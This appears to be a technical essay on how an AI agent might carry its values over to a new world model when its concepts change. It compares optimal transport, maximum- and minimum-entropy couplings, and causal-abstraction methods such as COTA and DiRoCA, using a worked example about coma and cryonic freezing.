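Debouchage, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Transfer for Entropic Optimal Transport with Unknown Costs*, do not need to know the cost. If two regularised problems share a cost, dividing the new coupling by the reference coupling cancels it and leaves a factor for each point on either side. Their method adjusts these factors in small steps while gradually moving the old distributions towards the new ones, because a single large adjustment fails if the new points lie outside the range of the reference data. In one test, the hidden rule rotated points by 45 degrees, and the new data formed a different shape at 6.7 times the scale. The average matching error was 0.070, compared with 5.34 for a model trained on the reference matches and not adapted. When they rotated the target by a further 10 degrees, so the reference rule no longer quite applied, the error rose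 to 0.278.

These results make it plausible that an agent could extend trusted matches a long way if the same cost applies, but a change of world model puts that condition in doubt. Suppose that, in every case the doctors matched, patients with more brain activity also had better prospects of recovery. Both scores fit the trusted matches equally well. Frozen people are the first cases with no brain activity but a good prospect of recovery, so the trusted matches do not determine which score the agent should follow.

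### Ties that structure cannot break

Gromov–Wasserstein matching uses only the internal structure of the two models, which moves the dispute from the cost to the distances within the new model. In the running example, let "alive" and "dead" be at distance 1, measure distances between the new worlds by brain activity, and set p to 2. The total is then 0.205 at s = 0 and 0.269 at s = 0.2, and does not fall below 0.205 in between, so the method agrees with the direct cost. Distances based on the prospect of recovery again favour s = 0.2.

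The calculation also relies on the compatibility relation, which forbids matching "dead" with active. Without it, the old model consists of two worlds with the same probability and a single distance between them, and swapping them changes nothing. *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) gives a two-point example in which leaving the points in place and swapping them are both optimal. Every coupling then has a mirror image with the same total, in which "alive" and "dead" trade places and each transferred value V becomes 1 − V, so one of the two optimal couplings makes the agent protect people and the other makes it prefer them dead.

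Rioux and colleagues show when this happens with perfectly matching models. If no two worlds have identical distances to all the others, the Gromov–Wasserstein total is zero exactly when one model is a relabelling of the other, with all probabilities and distances preserved. That relabelling is unique if and only if the model has no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement of its worlds preserves every probability and distance. Ordinary transport has a similar weakness. *Empirical Optimal Transport under Estimated Costs* (2023) points out that the usual guarantees of a unique plan fail if the points form a regular or repetitive pattern.

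A small disturbance will usually break an exact tie, but not for a good reason. If "alive" had probability 0.51 instead of 0.50, the exchange would no longer be a perfect symmetry, and one of the two correspondences could be very slightly cheaper. Which one was cheaper would depend on how common the various states are, not on what it means to be alive.

De Blanc's corridor is symmetrical too, since reversing it and exchanging left with right gives the same corridor. The goal stayed at the right end because both models used the same sensor symbols and actions, which the method was not allowed to exchange. In the running example, a single trusted match between active and "alive" also breaks the symmetry. Both pieces of information link the two models from outside, and comparing the models' internal structures could not have provided them.

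## The case for the maximum-entropy correspondence

To find the cheapest coupling, someone has to say in numbers how badly each pair of worlds fits. If nobody can defend such numbers, the agent could use only what it already has, namely the two models' probabilities and the compatibility relation. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a general rule for reasoning from limited information. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from the demand that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. The *principle of maximum entropy* meets this demand by choosing, from all the distributions that agree with the information, the one with the highest entropy,

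H(P) = −Σ P log P.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A distribution with less entropy than the information allows favours some possibilities without evidence. Jaynes argues, for example, that someone with no information about correlations should not assume any exist.

A correspondence between two world models is a set of correlations, so the rule applies directly. We know the totals Q0 and Q1 and which pairs are forbidden, meaning they must have probability zero. The *maximum-entropy coupling* is the most spread-out coupling that satisfies these constraints.

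### An argument from counting

Jaynes also supports the rule by counting. Suppose the new model describes 100 people, of whom 30 are active, 40 are comatose and 30 are frozen, and the old model called 50 of them "alive". Those 50 must include the 30 active people, so the other 20 are comatose or frozen. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 comatose people, but about 33 quadrillion ways to choose 11 comatose and 9 frozen people, which is about 240,000 times as many. No other split can be chosen in more ways. With more people in the same proportions, its advantage over other splits grows exponentially, and the split that can be chosen in the most ways approaches two sevenths of each group, which is what the maximum-entropy coupling assigns.

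The count treats every choice of 20 people as equally likely, which assumes that a comatose person and a frozen person had the same chance of counting as alive. Jaynes warns that the prediction is reliable only if the analysis includes every constraint at work. If the old model always classified frozen people as dead, the true split is 20 to 0, however few ways there are to produce it.

Jaynes considered the maximum-entropy principle most useful when it fails, because a failure points to a missing constraint. Around 1900, physicists who used it (under another name) predicted the wrong heat capacities, and the missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels. A programmer who objects to an agent's new values may also have noticed a constraint that nobody wrote down, and the agent can add it and recompute. But no measurement contradicts a wrong value for frozen people the way measurements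 contradicted the physicists' predictions, so someone has to look for the mistake.

### The least informative correspondence

*Mutual information* measures how much one learns about the old world, on average, from being told the new one. It is

I = H(Q0) + H(Q1) − H(P).

Every coupling has the same Q0 and Q1, so the first two terms are fixed. The coupling with the highest entropy is therefore also the one with the lowest mutual information. The running example gives these figures, in bits, where s is again the probability that "alive" shares with frozen:

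| s | Entropy | Mutual information | Value of coma | Value of frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| about 0.086 | 2.18 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.67 |

Mutual information cannot fall to zero here, because learning that someone is active tells us that the old model classified them as alive. The remaining 0.40 bits come entirely from the forbidden pair.

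Armstrong suggested using a generalisation of mutual information to measure how hard it is to express the old model in the new model's features. When each model has one feature, this measure reduces to the quantity in the table. It is computed from the joint distribution, which the two models do not determine, so the measured difficulty could be anything from 0.40 to 0.72 bits.

### One answer, however the worlds are divided

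The maximum-entropy coupling is unique. If there were two, their average would also be a coupling, and it would have higher entropy than either because entropy is strictly concave. Two agents with the same models and the same relation will therefore reach the same values, as Jaynes demanded. *A survey of the Schrödinger problem and some of its connections* (Léonard, 2013) uses this uniqueness argument for a wider class of entropy problems and contrasts them with the Kantorovich problem, which can have infinitely many solutions.

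Critics of maximum entropy usually complain that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour gives red a probability of 1/2 if they list "red" and "blue", but 1/3 if they list "red", "light blue" and "dark blue". Jaynes concedes a version of this for continuous quantities, where the result depends on a measure m(x) that the principle does not determine.

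This complaint applies much less to couplings, because the models already fix the probability of each world. Suppose the new model divides "frozen" into "frozen in an odd-numbered tank" (0.1) and "frozen in an even-numbered tank" (0.2), and each can match the same old worlds that "frozen" could. Adding the two tank worlds together turns any coupling for the larger model into a coupling for the smaller one. This never raises the mutual information, and leaves it unchanged exactly when both tank worlds have the same proportions of "alive" and "dead". The least informative coupling for the larger model is therefore the one for the smaller model, with the probability of "frozen" split so that both tank worlds keep its proportions of "alive" and "dead". Both tank worlds get the value 0.286, and the values of "active" and "coma" do not change.

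Jaynes's measure also doesn't affect which coupling is chosen if the weight it gives each pair of worlds is the product of a weight for the old world and a weight for the new one. Each world's total probability is fixed, so these weights add the same amount to every coupling's score. The measure can change the answer only if the pairs' weights can't be split this way.

### Computing it by rescaling

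The standard method is *iterative proportional fitting*. *Copula-like inference for discrete bivariate distributions with rectangular supports* (2023) describes it as a procedure that adjusts a table until its rows and columns have specified sums, and notes that other fields call it Sinkhorn's algorithm or matrix scaling. For the running example we write 1 for each permitted pair and 0 for the forbidden one:

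| | Active | Coma | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |

First we rescale the rows so that each adds up to 0.5. "Alive" becomes 0.167 in every column, and "dead" becomes 0.25 under coma and under frozen. Then we rescale the columns to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3:

| | Active | Coma | Frozen | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Dead | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

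The columns are now right, but the rows are not, so we rescale the rows again, then the columns, and so on. After the first round, coma and frozen each have value 0.4. Later rounds give 0.326, 0.302, 0.292 and 0.288, converging to 2/7, or about 0.286. The result is (1, 0.286, 0.286) for active, coma and frozen.

To see why this finds the highest entropy, consider the ratio

P(alive, frozen) · P(dead, coma) / (P(alive, coma) · P(dead, frozen)).

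Multiplying a row or a column by a constant scales the top and bottom of this ratio by the same factor, so the ratio stays at its starting value of 1. Moving a little probability around the cycle changes the entropy at a rate equal to minus the logarithm of the ratio, and this rate is zero only when the ratio is 1. Setting the ratio to 1 gives (0.2 − s)(0.3 − s) = s(0.2 + s), so s = 0.06/0.7, or about 0.086.

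### How much depends on the compatibility relation

If we also permit "dead" to match active, the table starts with 1 everywhere, and a single round finishes the calculation. Every new world is then half "alive" and half "dead". This is the independent coupling, which, as *An Explicit Description of Extreme Points of the Set of Couplings* (2025) notes, has the highest possible entropy, H(Q0) + H(Q1). All three new worlds have value 0.5, so the agent no longer prefers any of them to the others.

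The same happens in any pair of models when every pair of worlds is permitted. Any preferences that survive a maximum-entropy transfer therefore come from the forbidden pairs or from other constraints people add. The result depends heavily on which pairs are forbidden. Forbidding "alive" with frozen gives (1, 0.5, 0), while forbidding "alive" with coma instead gives (1, 0, 0.67). A programmer who hesitates to rule anything out will produce an agent with weak preferences or none.

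Rogers's complaint about pairs that are compatible but very unlikely is particularly serious here. One far-fetched link between "dead" and active lowers the value of an active person from 1 to 0.5. A graded relation reduces this effect, but someone has to choose the weights. If the table starts with 0.01 for that link and 1 for the others, the values are about 0.98 for active and 0.30 for coma and frozen.

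### A dial between spread and cost

Numbers of this kind can also come from a cost. *Entropy-regularised transport* chooses the coupling that minimises

Σ c(w0, w1) · P(w0, w1) − γ · H(P),

where γ sets how much the entropy counts. The same rescaling procedure solves it if each permitted pair starts with e^(−c/γ) instead of 1. Cheap pairs then start with more weight than expensive ones. As γ falls towards zero the answer approaches a cheapest coupling, and as γ grows it approaches the maximum-entropy coupling.

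In the running example, the ratio that was 1 for the maximum-entropy coupling now equals e^(−Δ/γ). Inverse optimal transport uses this relation to recover Δ. With the brain-activity cost, Δ is 0.8. If γ is also 0.8, the ratio is 1/e and s is about 0.053, which gives the values (1, 0.37, 0.18). With the cost based on prospect of recovery, Δ is −1.

| γ | Brain activity: coma, frozen | Prospect of recovery: coma, frozen |
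|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.49, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.37, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.30, 0.26 | 0.26, 0.32 |
| very large | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.29 |

Regularisation removes the jump that made the cheapest coupling fragile. With γ = 0.8, moving the weight on recovery from 44% to 45% raises the value of frozen by about 0.003 instead of 0.67. But coma and frozen still swap ranks, because for every finite γ coma ranks higher exactly when Δ is positive. An agent with no other reason to prefer either would still reverse its choice, though it would now see very little at stake.

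The choice of cost is also as open to dispute as before. Debouchage and colleagues remark that people often use squared distance for convenience even when it distorts the task. We also have to choose γ, which is meaningful only relative to the scale of the costs, because doubling γ and all the costs leaves the coupling the same.

Physics offers a case in which the starting weights are not a matter of choice. Chetrite, Muratore-Ginanneschi and Schwieger (2021), in *E. Schrödinger's 1931 paper "On the Reversal of the Laws of Nature"*, translate the paper in which Erwin Schrödinger posed the problem. A large number of particles diffuse for a while. An observer knows how many started in each cell of space and how many finished in each, but not how many went from any particular cell to any other. Schrödinger asked which table of journeys is the most probable. He counted the ways to produce each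 table, much as Jaynes later did, and multiplied by the probability of the journeys involved. The answer is

c_kl = g_kl · ψ_k · φ_l.

Here c_kl is the number of particles that went from cell k to cell l, and g_kl is the probability that a particle starting in k reaches l. The factors ψ_k and φ_l correct the totals, as the row and column rescalings do. As the particles' fluctuations shrink, the solution approaches an optimal transport plan. *From the Schrödinger problem to the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (2010) shows this informally with Schrödinger's example, and Léonard surveys the general results.

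In Schrödinger's problem, the laws of diffusion determine g. An agent changing its world model has no such law, since "alive" does not diffuse into "frozen". Giving every permitted pair the same g is the maximum-entropy choice, and setting g to e^(−c/γ) instead adds a cost c.

### Whether ignorance should become indifference

With the values (1, 0.286, 0.286), the agent is indifferent between coma and frozen, though nobody told it that the two states are equally good. It had no information about which of them the old model's "alive" covered, and the transfer turned that ignorance into a preference. If it can freeze comatose patients for some trivial saving, it will, even though at s = 0 the procedure lowers expected value by 0.2.

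Defenders can reply that 0.286 is the correct expected value for an agent that knows so little. If two in seven frozen people would have counted as alive, and the agent cannot tell which, their average old utility is 0.286. Jaynes claims more generally that maximum-entropy estimates are "maximally noncommittal" and minimise the expected squared error. To use any other number, the agent would have to assume something about coma and frozen that it has no evidence for.

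But Jaynes also says that the principle reliably predicts only quantities whose distribution is sharply peaked. He estimates, for example, a quantity between 0 and 1 that governs how impurities in a crystal reflect neutrons. The estimate is 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and he concludes that no accurate estimate is possible. The old utility of a frozen person is even less certain, with a mean of 0.286 and a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a quantity in this range. Because the transfer keeps only the mean, the agent's values would be the same if doctors had examined thousands of cases and confirmed that exactly two sevenths of each group had counted as alive.

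The expected value of 0.286 may also not be the only reasonable one. The maximum-entropy calculation represents ignorance about which people counted as alive. An agent could instead be ignorant about which coupling is right, treat every s between 0 and 0.2 as equally likely, and average over them. The average s is 0.1, so coma would have value 0.25 and frozen 0.33, and the agent would prefer frozen.

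This alternative has a defect that maximum entropy avoids. If we split "frozen" into halves that differ only in tank number, and again treat all couplings as equally likely, the average value of frozen rises from 0.33 to 0.42 and that of coma falls to 0.18. Distinguishing tanks by number should not change the value of anyone's life. So if the agent must have a single number, maximum entropy is the better-justified way to choose it.

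The case for acting on that number is weaker. An agent that kept the whole joint distribution could see that the old utility of a frozen person is very uncertain, and might investigate before doing anything irreversible. If it kept the full set of couplings instead, it could also see that coma and frozen have not been compared at all, though it would then have no answer for some choices.

### Preferring the sharpest match

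One can instead choose the coupling with the lowest entropy, so that knowing the new world gives as much information as possible about the old one. Vidyasagar (2011), in *A Metric Between Probability Distributions on Finite Sets of Different Cardinalities*, used this coupling to measure the distance between two models with different sets of outcomes, in order to replace a large model of a control signal with a smaller one. An engineer doing this wants a nearly deterministic match because it loses as little information as possible. Vidyasagar proves that the best smaller model is always obtained by merging outcomes of the larger one.

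Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026), in *Learning from Totally Unpaired Data via Minimum Conditional Entropy Coupling*, list further uses in causal inference, steganography and dimensionality reduction, among others. In steganography, the receiver has to recover a hidden message from an ordinary-looking text, so the text should determine the message as fully as possible. They themselves learn a classifier from data that doesn't record which features go with which class. In their example, separate surveys show that 55% of mobile devices run operating system A, 95% use 5G and 52% have a certain bug. Minimising entropy leads to the prediction that the bug affects exactly the devices that run A on 5G, since that group can make up 52% of the total.

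The justification for this is a "predictability assumption" that some accurate predictor exists. If none does, the goal is out of reach anyway, so ignoring that case does no harm. On synthetic data, the method beat a baseline that used only the frequency of each class, as long as the features determined the class fairly well. On real data, it could do worse than the baseline when the features did not.

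Because entropy is concave, the minimum-entropy coupling in the running example must be one of the two extreme couplings. The table of entropies shows that it is the one at s = 0.2, which gives the values (1, 0, 0.67). This coupling retains more of the original variance in utility than the maximum-entropy one does (0.183 against 0.107), so the agent keeps stronger preferences, and they would fade more slowly over repeated changes of model. But the choice depends only on the probabilities, not on any medical difference between coma and freezing. Coma gets the value 0 because its probability, 0.4, is closer to the 0.5 probability of "dead" than frozen's 0.3 is. If the probabilities of coma and frozen were exchanged, frozen would have value 0 and coma 0.67. Maximum entropy would give both 0.286 either way.

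Without the compatibility relation, the method, like Gromov–Wasserstein matching, cannot distinguish "alive" from "dead". Four couplings then tie for the lowest entropy, two of which give coma the value 1 and two the value 0. Li and colleagues themselves note that frequencies cannot distinguish classes that are equally common. Vidyasagar gives a similar example, in which one model's outcomes are true and false and the other's are heads and tails, and argues that neither pairing is more natural. Ignoring what the outcomes mean may be reasonable when measuring a distance between signals, but not when transferring values.

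Minimum entropy is also hard to compute. *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, and gives a fast method that comes within 1 bit of the minimum. With only two old worlds, every coupling meets this guarantee, even the independent one, because mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit.

The predictability assumption is riskier for an agent than for a classifier. A classifier that assumes a sharp match where there is none makes some wrong predictions, which paired data can reveal. An agent that settles on s = 0.2 when s = 0 is right will freeze its comatose patients because it wrongly expects a gain from an action that causes a loss.

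## The case for a correspondence that respects cause and effect

The minimum-cost coupling and the maximum-entropy coupling both use only the probabilities that the two models assign before the agent acts. But an agent needs values to choose between actions, and both models usually predict what those actions will do. These predictions are further evidence about the correspondence. If the old model predicts that a treatment saves lives, then the treatment's effects in the new model should translate into saved lives. A coupling that fails this check will mislead the agent about its old goal when it is choosing what to do.

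A translation can fit the measurements and still mislead about the effects of actions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from cholesterol research. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it. A diet that raises either one can raise the total, but the effect on heart disease depends on which one it raises. So although the total can be calculated from LDL and HDL, no single prediction about the effect of raising it is right for both diets.

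### Causal models and exact transformations

In a *structural causal model*, an equation for each variable computes its value from other variables and a noise term. A probability distribution over the noise determines how likely each combination of values is. To *intervene* on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations unchanged. Rubenstein and colleagues also include the list of allowed interventions in the model.

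Their example has two light bulbs in a room with a window. Each bulb is on with probability 0.5, and the window lets in light with probability 0.5. The room is light if any of the three provides light, so it is light with probability 7/8. The allowed interventions are removing one bulb, which lowers the probability of light to 3/4, and removing both, which lowers it to 1/2. Observing a variable is different from setting it. Someone who sees that the room is dark learns that both bulbs are off, but someone who forces the room to be dark learns nothing about the bulbs.

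Suppose that a new, detailed model and an old, coarse model are both causal models. A map τ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, and a map ω takes each allowed intervention in the new model to one in the old. The old model is an *exact transformation* of the new one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(new distribution after i) = old distribution after ω(i).

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. The condition requires both routes to give the same distribution, or in mathematical terms, that the diagram of the two routes commutes. *Causal abstraction* is the general name for such correspondences.

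The map ω must also cover every intervention in the coarse model and preserve the order of interventions. If one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues show why order matters with a model in which two variables always sum to zero. If ω could ignore order, doing nothing in this model could correspond to intervening in the coarse model to hold the sum at zero.

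For an agent, exactness has a useful consequence. If we multiply both sides of the condition by the old utilities and add up, we get

Σ Q1(w1 after i) · V(w1) = Σ Q0(w0 after ω(i)) · U(w0).

Every action on the list therefore has the same expected value in both models, so the agent ranks these actions as it did before the change. Any coupling preserves the average value, so it guarantees this equality for doing nothing. An exact transformation guarantees it for every intervention on the list.

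The guarantee also preserves the old model's mistakes. An agent usually replaces a model because some of its predictions were wrong. If these included predictions about actions, the agent should not adjust its values to reproduce the wrong predictions. The method therefore needs either a set of actions whose effects the old model predicted correctly or an experiment in which people judge the results by the old concepts.

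### Closing the loopholes in the definition

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that exact transformations can connect unrelated models. Suppose no interventions are allowed and each model gives probability 1 to a single state. Mapping every state of one model to the state that has probability 1 in the other is then an exact transformation, in either direction. To exclude such cases, they define a *uniform transformation*, which must be exact for every distribution over the detailed model's noise.

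The freedom to choose ω creates another loophole. Take two models with the same two switches. In one, the first switch controls the second, and we may set only the first. In the other, the switches are independent, but we may only set both to the same position. The models then match perfectly despite their different causal structures. Beckers and Halpern remove this loophole by deriving ω from τ. Setting some detailed variables translates into setting a coarse variable to a value only if τ maps the detailed states that remain possible to exactly the coarse states with that value. They call the result a *τ-abstraction* if τ also reaches every coarse state.

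Stricter definitions of causal abstraction require more interventions to have counterparts. In a *strong* abstraction, every intervention in the coarse model must have a counterpart in the detailed one. A *constructive* abstraction also requires each coarse variable to summarise its own separate group of detailed variables. Some useful models fail these tests. For example, an object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy, but changing the mass alone changes the energies by amounts that depend on the velocity and height. That change therefore has no single counterpart in the energy model, which is an abstraction only if interventions on mass alone are excluded.

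Several correspondences may meet the conditions these definitions set. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. The number of correspondences that qualify depends on which interventions are on the list.

### What one action reveals about coma and freezing

In the running example, τ has to be stochastic, as de Blanc's translation was. If τ were an ordinary function, each new world would correspond to a single old one, and the total probability of "alive" could only be 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 or 1, not 0.5. Let c be the probability that a comatose person counts as "alive" and f the same probability for a frozen person. Since "alive" has utility 1 and "dead" 0, c and f are also the transferred values of coma and frozen.

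Suppose a treatment thaws two thirds of the frozen people but leaves them in a coma. It changes the new model's probabilities from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The old model does not distinguish freezing from death, but it includes the treatment as an action and predicts that it raises the probability of "alive" from 0.5 to 0.6. If c and f stay the same when the agent acts, we have two equations:

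before the treatment: 0.3 + 0.4c + 0.3f = 0.5

after the treatment: 0.3 + 0.6c + 0.1f = 0.6

The only solution is c = 0.5 and f = 0. These equations are the condition for an exact transformation, applied first to doing nothing and then to the treatment. Every coupling satisfies the first, but they make very different predictions about the second:

| s | Value of coma | Value of frozen | Predicted probability of "alive" after treatment |
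|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.600 |
| about 0.086 (maximum entropy) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.483 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.367 |

The maximum-entropy coupling predicts that the treatment makes no difference, because it gives coma and frozen the same value. The coupling at s = 0.2 predicts that thawing people kills some of them. Observation without action could not have distinguished these couplings.

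Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.2c − 0.2f = 0.1. The treatment moves 0.2 of probability from frozen to coma and adds 0.1 to "alive", so a comatose person must be worth 0.5 more than a frozen one. This difference does not depend on the compatibility relation. If we also allowed "dead" to describe active people, the individual values would no longer be certain, but the difference would still be 0.5.

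The treatment also distinguishes two translations that structure alone could not. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that an exact transformation can remain exact after we swap values that have the same probability, even if the swap makes no causal sense. "Alive" and "dead" are equally likely before the treatment, so without the compatibility relation, a translation could swap them. After the treatment, the swapped translation gives "alive" a probability of 0.4, whereas the old model predicts 0.6.

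The agent can learn about the difference between two worlds only from an action that changes the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a different treatment cures half of the comatose people and half of the frozen ones, so the new probabilities are (0.65, 0.2, 0.15). Coma and frozen are still in the ratio 4 to 3, so the predicted probability of "alive" is 0.75 under every coupling.

The old model's predictions also need to be precise. If it should have predicted 0.59 instead of 0.60 for thawing, the value of frozen would be 0.03 instead of 0. A prediction of 0.7 would match no coupling, because the possible range runs from 0.367 to 0.6. The agent would then know that it had made a mistake somewhere, which it could not learn from the optimal-transport or maximum-entropy coupling alone.

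### Whether the correspondence stays the same when the agent acts

The calculation assumes that P(old world | new world) is *invariant*, meaning that the action does not change it. For example, a person who is comatose after being thawed must be as likely to count as "alive" as someone who was comatose all along. The assumption is reasonable if the new model's description of a coma includes everything that affects whether the old concept applies. It fails if thawed people differ from other comatose people in some relevant way that the new model leaves out.

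For example, suppose the true values are 0.25 for coma and 0.33 for frozen before the treatment, and that five in six thawed people count as alive because the clinic thaws the best-preserved bodies first. If the people who stay frozen still have a value of 0.33, the probability of "alive" again rises to 0.6. An agent that assumed invariance would conclude that frozen people have no value, even though they are worth more than the people who were comatose from the start.

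The new model could describe thawed people separately, but their value would be a third unknown, and the agent would have only two equations. Thawed people also have zero probability before the treatment, so the undisturbed models contain no information about them. The agent would need to take further actions, such as thawing people chosen at random, to separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of selection.

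### Learning the correspondence from data

Real models have many more worlds, and the agent has samples instead of exact probabilities. Researchers therefore replace the exact condition with an *abstraction error*, the distance between the results of the two routes, usually averaged over interventions. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) warn that minimising this error is not enough if the method can also choose the coarse model, because mapping everything to a single value makes both routes give the same result and reduces the error to zero. They add a penalty for lost information, which they measure by trying to reconstruct the detailed model from the coarse one. In their example, removing environmental stress from a model of smoking and cancer causes no abstraction error but an information loss of 0.44.

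An agent that keeps its old model fixed cannot collapse it in this way. But the reconstruction spreads probability evenly over all the detailed outcomes a coarse outcome could represent, which is the same appeal to ignorance that supports maximum entropy.

Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, combine causal consistency with the methods of the previous two sections. Their method, COTA, takes the causal graph of each model (which variables affect which), a list of interventions with their counterparts, and samples from both models with and without the interventions. It does not need the equations. For each intervention i it looks for a coupling Pᵢ between the two resulting distributions, and minimises

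Σᵢ [ κ · transport cost of Pᵢ + λ · causal mismatch between Pᵢ and Pᵢ₊₁ − μ · H(Pᵢ) ],

where κ, λ and μ are weights. COTA then averages the couplings, or the stochastic maps it derives from them, into a single map from the detailed model to the coarse one. Using one map for every intervention amounts to the invariance assumption. The entropy term makes the set of couplings unique, as it does in entropy-regularised transport.

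The transport cost of matching a detailed state with a coarse one is the number of interventions on the list, minus the number that agree with the detailed state and whose counterparts agree with the coarse one. Suppose the list consists of doing nothing, making everyone smoke and making nobody smoke. Matching a smoker with a smoker then has a cost of 1, because two of the three interventions agree with both. Matching a smoker with a non-smoker has a cost of 2.

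The causal mismatch comes from *do-calculus*, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions. To predict what happens if we set a variable to b, we keep only the states in which it equals b and divide their probabilities by the probability of b given the variable's direct causes. COTA penalises couplings whose totals don't satisfy this relation. In the printed objective, this penalty should have no effect, because it depends only on the couplings' totals, which the samples already fix. But Felekis and colleagues report larger errors when the penalty's weight, λ, is close to zero. This may be because their program lets the totals vary, or because changing λ also altered the balance between transport cost and entropy, since the weights have to add up to 1.

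### How well COTA works

To test a learned map, Felekis and colleagues left out one intervention, learned the map from the others, and measured how well it predicted the missing result. They compared COTA with simpler methods, such as solving a separate transport problem for each intervention and averaging the couplings. They also replaced the intervention-based cost with the Hamming distance, which counts how many entries differ between two states. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon error, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

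| Problem | Method | Intervention-based cost | Hamming cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, tar and cancer; interventions on smoking | COTA | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| | Separate transport problems, couplings averaged | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| Smoking, tar and cancer; two interventions on tar | COTA | 0.249 | 0.229 |
| Larger lung cancer simulation | COTA | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| | Separate transport problems, maps averaged | 0.294 | 0.350 |
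| Battery manufacturing | COTA | 0.379 | 0.220 |

In the first problem, the detailed model is a chain from smoking to tar to cancer, and the coarse model leaves out tar. The intervention-based cost reduced COTA's error from 0.087 to 0.010. But a simpler method, which solves separate transport problems with the same cost, had an error of 0.013, and the difference is within the margin of error. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the cost, which is where COTA uses the knowledge of which interventions correspond. COTA's weights were also chosen from 100 combinations, while the simpler method had none to tune.

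The larger lung cancer simulation gives better evidence for COTA's other terms. COTA had an error of 0.263, compared with 0.294 for the best simpler method with either cost function, and the margins of error do not overlap. But when error was measured by Wasserstein distance, COTA did no better than the best simpler method.

The intervention-based cost did worse than Hamming distance when there were few interventions. Felekis and colleagues explain that a short list of interventions gives almost every pair the same cost, so the cost contains little information. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has just discovered a new kind of situation and has tried few actions there. Hamming distance, however, works only if the two models describe their states in comparable entries.

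The battery data come from two laboratories that studied the same manufacturing step. One measured the coating at several places on each battery part, and the other recorded a single figure. Felekis and colleagues used COTA's map to combine the two datasets and predict results for settings they had left out. The average error was lower than with an earlier method that needs complete causal models (for example, 0.80 against 1.22 in one of the three tests), though the uncertainties overlap.

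### Allowing for a change of circumstances

A map can also fail when background conditions change. If more comas result from drowning and fewer from strokes, the old proportion of comatose people who count as alive may no longer be right. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) addresses this with a method called DiRoCA, which looks for the map with the smallest worst-case error across all noise distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one. With a distance of zero, this approximates an exact transformation. As the distance grows, it approaches Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation.

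The theory gives a distance within which the true distribution lies with high probability, but it shrinks slowly as data accumulate. For a model with six variables, making it ten times smaller takes about a million times as much data. The worst-case error has an upper bound that grows with the size of the map's coefficients. Maps that respond less strongly to the detailed model are therefore safer, but an agent using such a map might have weaker preferences.

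In tests with noise added to all the data, DiRoCA had an average error of 268 on the battery problem, compared with 320 for a similar method without the protection. Both figures varied by about 140 between runs. On coloured images of digits, the errors were 48 for DiRoCA and 471 for the best alternative. These results use the distance that worked best in each case. With the distance that the theory recommends, DiRoCA's errors were 297 on the battery problem and 215 on the digits. In two simple linear problems without added noise, the unprotected method did slightly better, so the protection can increase error when conditions do not change.

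### Who decides which actions correspond

COTA and DiRoCA both require someone to supply ω, and a wrong ω can reverse an agent's values. If the agent in the running example paired thawing with an old action that lowers the probability of "alive" to 0.4, it would find a value of 0.07 for coma and 0.57 for frozen. In a linear lung cancer simulation with some interventions paired wrongly, DiRoCA's error was 304 at its best distance, practically the same as the unprotected method's 306, and 459 at the recommended distance.

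Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ, which leaves one map to find instead of two. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) does something similar in a different framework, where a single map also determines how the effects of interventions translate. But an agent that doesn't know τ can't derive ω from it. Each candidate for τ comes with its own ω, and the agent can only check whether the two are consistent with each other.

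Other methods learn ω from data. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) builds a coarse causal model and maps for states and interventions, and describes an earlier method that learns how to translate shifts in detailed variables into coarse interventions. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists another that learns ω while fitting a simplified substitute for the detailed model. These methods are less helpful for transferring values because they also learn some or all of the coarse model. Programmers stated the agent's goal in a particular old model, and a newly learned model may have no variable that means "alive".

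Many agents have a better answer because they already know which of their own actions correspond. De Blanc's corridor agent sends the same motor commands whichever model it uses, so ω matches each command with itself. This matching does not depend on anyone's view of coma or freezing, but it does require the old model to predict what the command will do in the relevant situation. A model whose only states are "alive" and "dead" may predict the effects of thawing badly.

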